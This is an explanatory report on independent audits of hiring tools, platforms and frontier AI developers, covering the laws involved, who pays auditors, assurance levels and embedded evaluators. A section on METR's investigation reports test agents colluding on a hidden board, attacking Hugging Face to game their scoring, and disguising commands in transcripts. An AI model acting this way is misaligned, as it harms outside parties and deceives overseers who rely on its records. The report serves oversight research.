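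### New York's missing audits

California's rules for auditors haven't taken effect, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, employers can't use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

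The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

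In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, to check how many had complied. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which the researchers call "null compliance". An employer with a bad audit result also had a reason not to publish it, because doing so could invite a discrimination claim.

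The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools.

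New York sensibly barred auditors who had helped to build or use the tool, or who had a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. These rules have little effect if most employers publish no audit and the city rarely finds out why. California could have the same problem, since its register will also rely partly on people to report misconduct, and the customers harmed by a poor audit may never read it.

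### The EU's yearly audits of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, has a stronger audit rule. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission, which supervises them, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

Its independence rules go further than California's in some ways. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services connected with the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, though that is still long enough for an auditor to become reluctant to lose the income.

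The auditor checks whether the platform meets each of its obligations and gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't "positive", the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations or explain why it won't. It must send the reports to the Commission and publish them within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential parts from the public version.

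The first reports appeared in late 2024, so the EU has largely avoided New York's problem of audits that nobody can find. But the reports are hard to use, because one failed obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with a minor lapse can get the same overall result as one that fails on many points, so readers have to go through the obligations one by one.

It is less clear whether the audits make platforms safer. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, a few months before the first audit reports. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue ticks and shortcomings in its advertisement archive and researchers' access to its data. The regulator's own investigation found these problems first. But platforms may also fix problems quietly because they expect an audit, and those fixes wouldn't appear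 in a list of fines.

The two schemes suggest that a regulator has to check whether audits take place, read them, and sometimes investigate for itself. The EU does more of this than New York did, probably because the Act covers a few dozen services while New York's law applies to employers across the city.

### Who should pay the auditor

In California, New York and the EU, the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. This puts the cost on the business that profits from the product and makes access easier, because the company wants the audit finished. But the auditor also depends on the company it is judging for its next contract.

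Defenders of this arrangement reply that an auditor depends on its reputation, because nobody will pay for reports that nobody believes. That defence is weaker for the new AI compliance firms that Langenbucher warns about, which have little reputation to lose. Suppose an audit firm expects to earn £60,000 a year from the filter company for the next three years, and a harsh report would lose it the client. A lenient report would keep the £180,000, with a 5% chance that the leniency is discovered. For honesty to be more profitable, discovery would have to cost the firm at least £3.6 million in other business (£180,000 divided by 0.05). A large accountancy firm might have that much business to lose, but a start-up with four clients doesn't.

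If the chance of exposure were 50% instead, £360,000 would be enough. Rechecking some of an auditor's work can therefore make a small firm much more reliable. These figures are invented. Most auditors also care about doing the job properly, but a buyer shouldn't have to depend on that.

Auditors can come under pressure without anyone acting improperly. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, CalMatters reports. An evaluator that annoys a developer may not get early access to its next model.

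| Who chooses and who pays | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company does both | Easy access | The auditor wants the next contract |
| The state chooses, the company pays | A harsh report doesn't lose the client | It needs enough good auditors and a competent state |
| Customers do both | The auditor works for the people who rely on it | The company can refuse access |
| Public or charitable money | No fees from the companies under review | Budgets can shrink, and donors have interests too |

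The best evidence on changing the arrangement comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own auditors to measure emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a random part of the group, the researchers changed several things at once:

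1. They assigned the auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. A second team repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

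The experiment strongly supports California's idea of assigning auditors, with two reservations. First, it can't show which of the four changes mattered most, so a state that assigned auditors but never rechecked their work might get less of the benefit. Second, a chimney reading has a right answer that a second team can confirm. A filter test is similar, because another laboratory can send the same messages to the same version of the filter, but an auditor's judgement that a company takes complaints seriously is much harder to repeat.

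Assigning auditors also requires a large pool of them. If only three organisations can test a certain kind of model and two have worked for its developer, the state can choose only one without that conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, to replace reliance on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. That might enlarge the pool, but the clearinghouse would need funding, and its funders would also need scrutiny.

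No client paid for some of the best-known checks on algorithms. The Assembly committee gives the example of Twitter users who noticed in 2020 that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. Outsiders like these are independent of the company, but they can test only what the public can access, which excludes the filter company's change records.

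The school group can solve part of this problem by sharing the cost of a test with other school groups. Together they can choose the laboratory, pay it a fixed fee and supply the messages, so the laboratory has no reason to please the filter company. The contract should require the laboratory to send the full results to every school group and the company at the same time. The company could have ten days to point out factual mistakes but no power to delay the report. The groups could also have a second laboratory rerun a tenth of the messages to keep the first one careful.

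The schools can't make the filter company open its records, so for an audit of its internal procedures they will probably have to accept an auditor the company pays. They can still ask for an auditor who has done no other work for the company in the past year, a fee fixed in advance, and the complete report, including the list of everything the company wouldn't show the auditor.

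## Auditing a frontier AI developer

The school group can negotiate who audits a filter company, but it has almost no leverage over the developer of the language model behind its chatbot. Any independent examination of that developer depends on legislation and on what the developer will accept. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Until then, outside evaluators get their deepest access by invitation from developers, who set most of the terms.

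### What the rules demand

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Mondaq, California and New York already had similar safety laws for the largest developers, but Illinois went further by requiring these companies to hire an independent auditor every year.

A developer must be audited if it meets two thresholds. First, it must have a "frontier model", meaning one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That amount of computing would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Second, the developer and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first meets both thresholds if that is later.

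From 2028, each of these developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework sets out which capabilities the developer would treat as dangerous, how it would reduce the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could therefore report that a developer ignored its own framework, which no filter can detect. But the developer writes the framework, so a developer that sets very loose thresholds could still pass the audit.

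The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but standards for auditing frontier AI are only starting to appear, so the audit will depend heavily on which auditor the developer picks.

The auditor must state in a report whether the developer substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency-management agency and Attorney General. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue, so a developer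 with something serious to hide might choose to pay it rather than be audited.

The EU asks for an outside test of the model instead of an audit of the company. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as their own staff. The Code allows two exceptions:

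- The model is similar to one whose risks the developer already understands well, and is at least as safe.
- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, a much stronger reason to cooperate than the Illinois penalty.

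Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company that chooses a narrow assessment and describes it as keeping the pledge. If enacted, the FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify developers' claims.

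### Examining the whole company

Brundage and colleagues give a detailed plan for auditing a frontier AI developer. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the practical problems but would also benefit if audits became common.

The proposed auditor would look at four risks: people misusing AI systems, systems behaving in ways nobody intended, theft or tampering, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm. For each risk, the auditor would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

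The evidence would come from the developer's models and software, its governance and its computing hardware. Evidence from the hardware could help an auditor detect a model that the developer trained but didn't disclose. If the developer's chips ran for 116 days but its disclosed training runs account for only 80 days, the auditor would have to ask about the other 36.

Examining one model would be cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which the result could mislead. Applied to the developer behind the school's chatbot, they could look like this:

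- The auditor tests the developer's best-known model, while the school uses a cheaper one with weaker safeguards.
- The developer relaxes a filter a week after the audit.
- The model refuses harmful requests in conversation but carries them out once someone connects it to email and other tools.
- The public service is secure, but a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from a research server and runs it without any safeguards.

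An auditor can check a developer's claims by rerunning a sample of its internal tests and comparing the results. The auditor can also check that the audited model is the same as the one customers use by comparing statistical patterns in their output. Some tests look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly so that it seems less capable. At the end of the audit, the developer can correct factual errors. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

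### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on the findings. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through its API, with and without safety filters; some internal documents | The tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous capability | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
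| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Parts of the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across departments | The developer's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in records outside the sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, including internal messages about safety | The developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
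| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; surprise inspections | The developer is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose again that the developer promises to hold back each new model until outside testers have finished. At AAL-1, the auditor would largely accept the developer's statement that it kept the promise. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare the testers' records with the release log and interview the people who approved the release. At AAL-3, the auditor would follow the decision while the managers were making it. AAL-4 is for situations in which one side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

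Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. An auditor in Illinois will probably need something close to AAL-2, because an AAL-1 audit can't detect whether a developer's staff ignore its written procedures. Such an audit would cost about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

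### Access before the summer of 2026

At the end of 2025, practice was well below these levels. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and the developer could influence when they worked and what they published. METR's review of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage people's work was one of the few assessments to reach AAL-1.

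For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically. But the developers approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, so readers of the public report can't tell how much the developers held back.

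An outside reviewer can be useful without finding any hidden capability. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and Anthropic's interpretation of the answers, and cited its own earlier research on how unreliable such surveys are. A school that read only Anthropic's report would probably have missed these problems. Despite this criticism, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later.

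### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders examine its records, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one of the most detailed public accounts of what outside investigators can learn inside a frontier developer.

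The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI intended them to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

The investigation went as follows:

1. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI limited the dates to 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat.
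2. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices for a planned two days.
3. They questioned how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of records, which brought the total to six days.
4. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.
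5. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
6. They sent OpenAI a private report, and OpenAI decided which non-public information to remove from the published version.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they set up inside a shared software store, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes, but they didn't use the codes because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring program worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

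Some AI agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small-scale disguises of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If that share held for all 1,300 transcripts, about 90 would contain a false entry. Auditors who rely on such transcripts therefore need a second record to compare them with, such as logs from the servers the agents contacted.

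METR discloses that a small part of the agents' communication was missing from its data. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also admits that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

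METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit, or about $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went on experiments. According to an article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page, the model that did this work came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Related models tend to make similar mistakes, so it might have overlooked or excused behaviour that an unrelated model would have flagged.

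The credits could also affect who can investigate. A university team that OpenAI didn't want to help would have to raise $400,000 to analyse the same records in the same way. A public fund, or a charge on all large developers, would let investigators choose a model from another company and pay for it themselves.

The Decoder reports that METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. Investigators would examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months. Its own six-day investigation did not cover the fixes, so the public can't learn from its report whether the same thing could happen again.

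The investigation also covered only one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's Attorney General, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents that show a "loss of control". Even if the real number is much smaller, an evaluator could not investigate them all in this way by visiting for a few days each time.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

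After the attack, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, which means giving them lasting access to its staff and systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise in September. By December 2026 Anthropic had come much closer to keeping its promise.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

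Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted information. These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they worried about exposing trade secrets.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators. METR is in the highest tier, and the others get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in that tier need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Evaluators described as "independent" could therefore differ greatly in how free they are to criticise a developer.

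OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, and ITPro describes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models while they are in training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.
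- **METR** will assess alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training.

Depending on the project, the assessors can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is far more than most evaluators had a year earlier. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the access much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.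 If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible organisations but finds that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He thinks it may well satisfy the White House accord, which suggests that the accord demands little.

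METR's access at Anthropic is roughly what AAL-2 calls for. It falls short of AAL-3, under which an auditor could examine any part of the company, including the architecture of its models. OpenAI's assessors have deep access to particular subjects but a much narrower view of the company. Both developers still choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's October dismissals

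In early October, between Altman's promise and the announcement of the four assessors, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets.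 He denies ever sharing any.

OpenAI, however, said in a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that a thorough investigation found all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the breach went beyond what they had described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

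An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but six weeks later the company named METR as one of its four assessors.

The dismissals could still make audits less informative. Documents rarely record that a manager rushed a test or that a team stopped trusting a monitoring tool, so auditors depend on employees to tell them. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who doesn't know what the company allows them to disclose may say nothing. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A written list of what employees may tell an assessor would also help by protecting both the employees and the company's secrets.

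### What verification can establish

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the approach behind California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers. Because developers have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then verify their claims.

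The Carnegie report defends this approach by arguing that disclosure and verification produce evidence for better rules later. Lawmakers who act before they understand a risk may lock in a bad rule, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. The report calls SB 53 only a first step and says California needs more capable evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

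Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A verifier can confirm that the developer ran the tests it described, got the results it reported, and tested the same model it sells. The verifier can also point out that the tests were too easy. It can't prove that no other prompt would get the model to help, and it can't decide how much risk the public should accept. Legislators have to decide that, but the Illinois and California laws mostly leave it to the developer's own framework.

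Very few people have the expertise for this work. One of the Carnegie report's authors works at Transluce, which OpenAI named as an assessor six days after publication, and another has since joined Anthropic. Neither fact discredits the report, but a state that wants verifiers with no ties to any developer will have few to choose from.

### What the school can learn from an audit

Suppose the school's chatbot runs on a model from a developer that Illinois covers, and the first audit report appears in 2028. The school can read the redacted copy, but it will find little there about the harms that worry it most. According to Mondaq, the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot helps one pupil hurt a classmate, the harm is far below that threshold. Brundage and colleagues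 note that the California and New York laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence and self-harm, and that the EU's Code covers them only in part.

The audit doesn't replace the filter either. Over 190 school days, the filter misses about 950 of the pupils' 9,500 harmful messages, and the school will learn more about those misses by testing the filter than from any audit of the developer.

An audit is more useful for decisions about the developer itself.

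| What the auditor finds | What the school could do |
|---|---|
| The developer released models before it had finished testing them | Wait a few weeks before moving pupils to a new model, and test it together with the filter first |
| Its controls over customer data are weak | Send it fewer details about pupils, or change developers |
| Its monitoring often misses agents that exceed their instructions | Keep the chatbot from sending email or opening files |
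| It refused the auditor access to important records | Ask why, and treat its other safety claims with more caution |

Before acting on a finding, the school should check which models the auditor examined, when, and at what level of assurance. It should also check what the developer redacted and whether the auditor objected.

Some schools will have no audit report to read. The Illinois audit duty doesn't apply to a small company with $40 million in revenue that builds its own model for education, however many children use the product. A school can ask such a company to share the results of any outside evaluation and to promise notice before it changes the model. If the company has never let an outsider test the model, the school should run more of its own tests before pupils use the chatbot.
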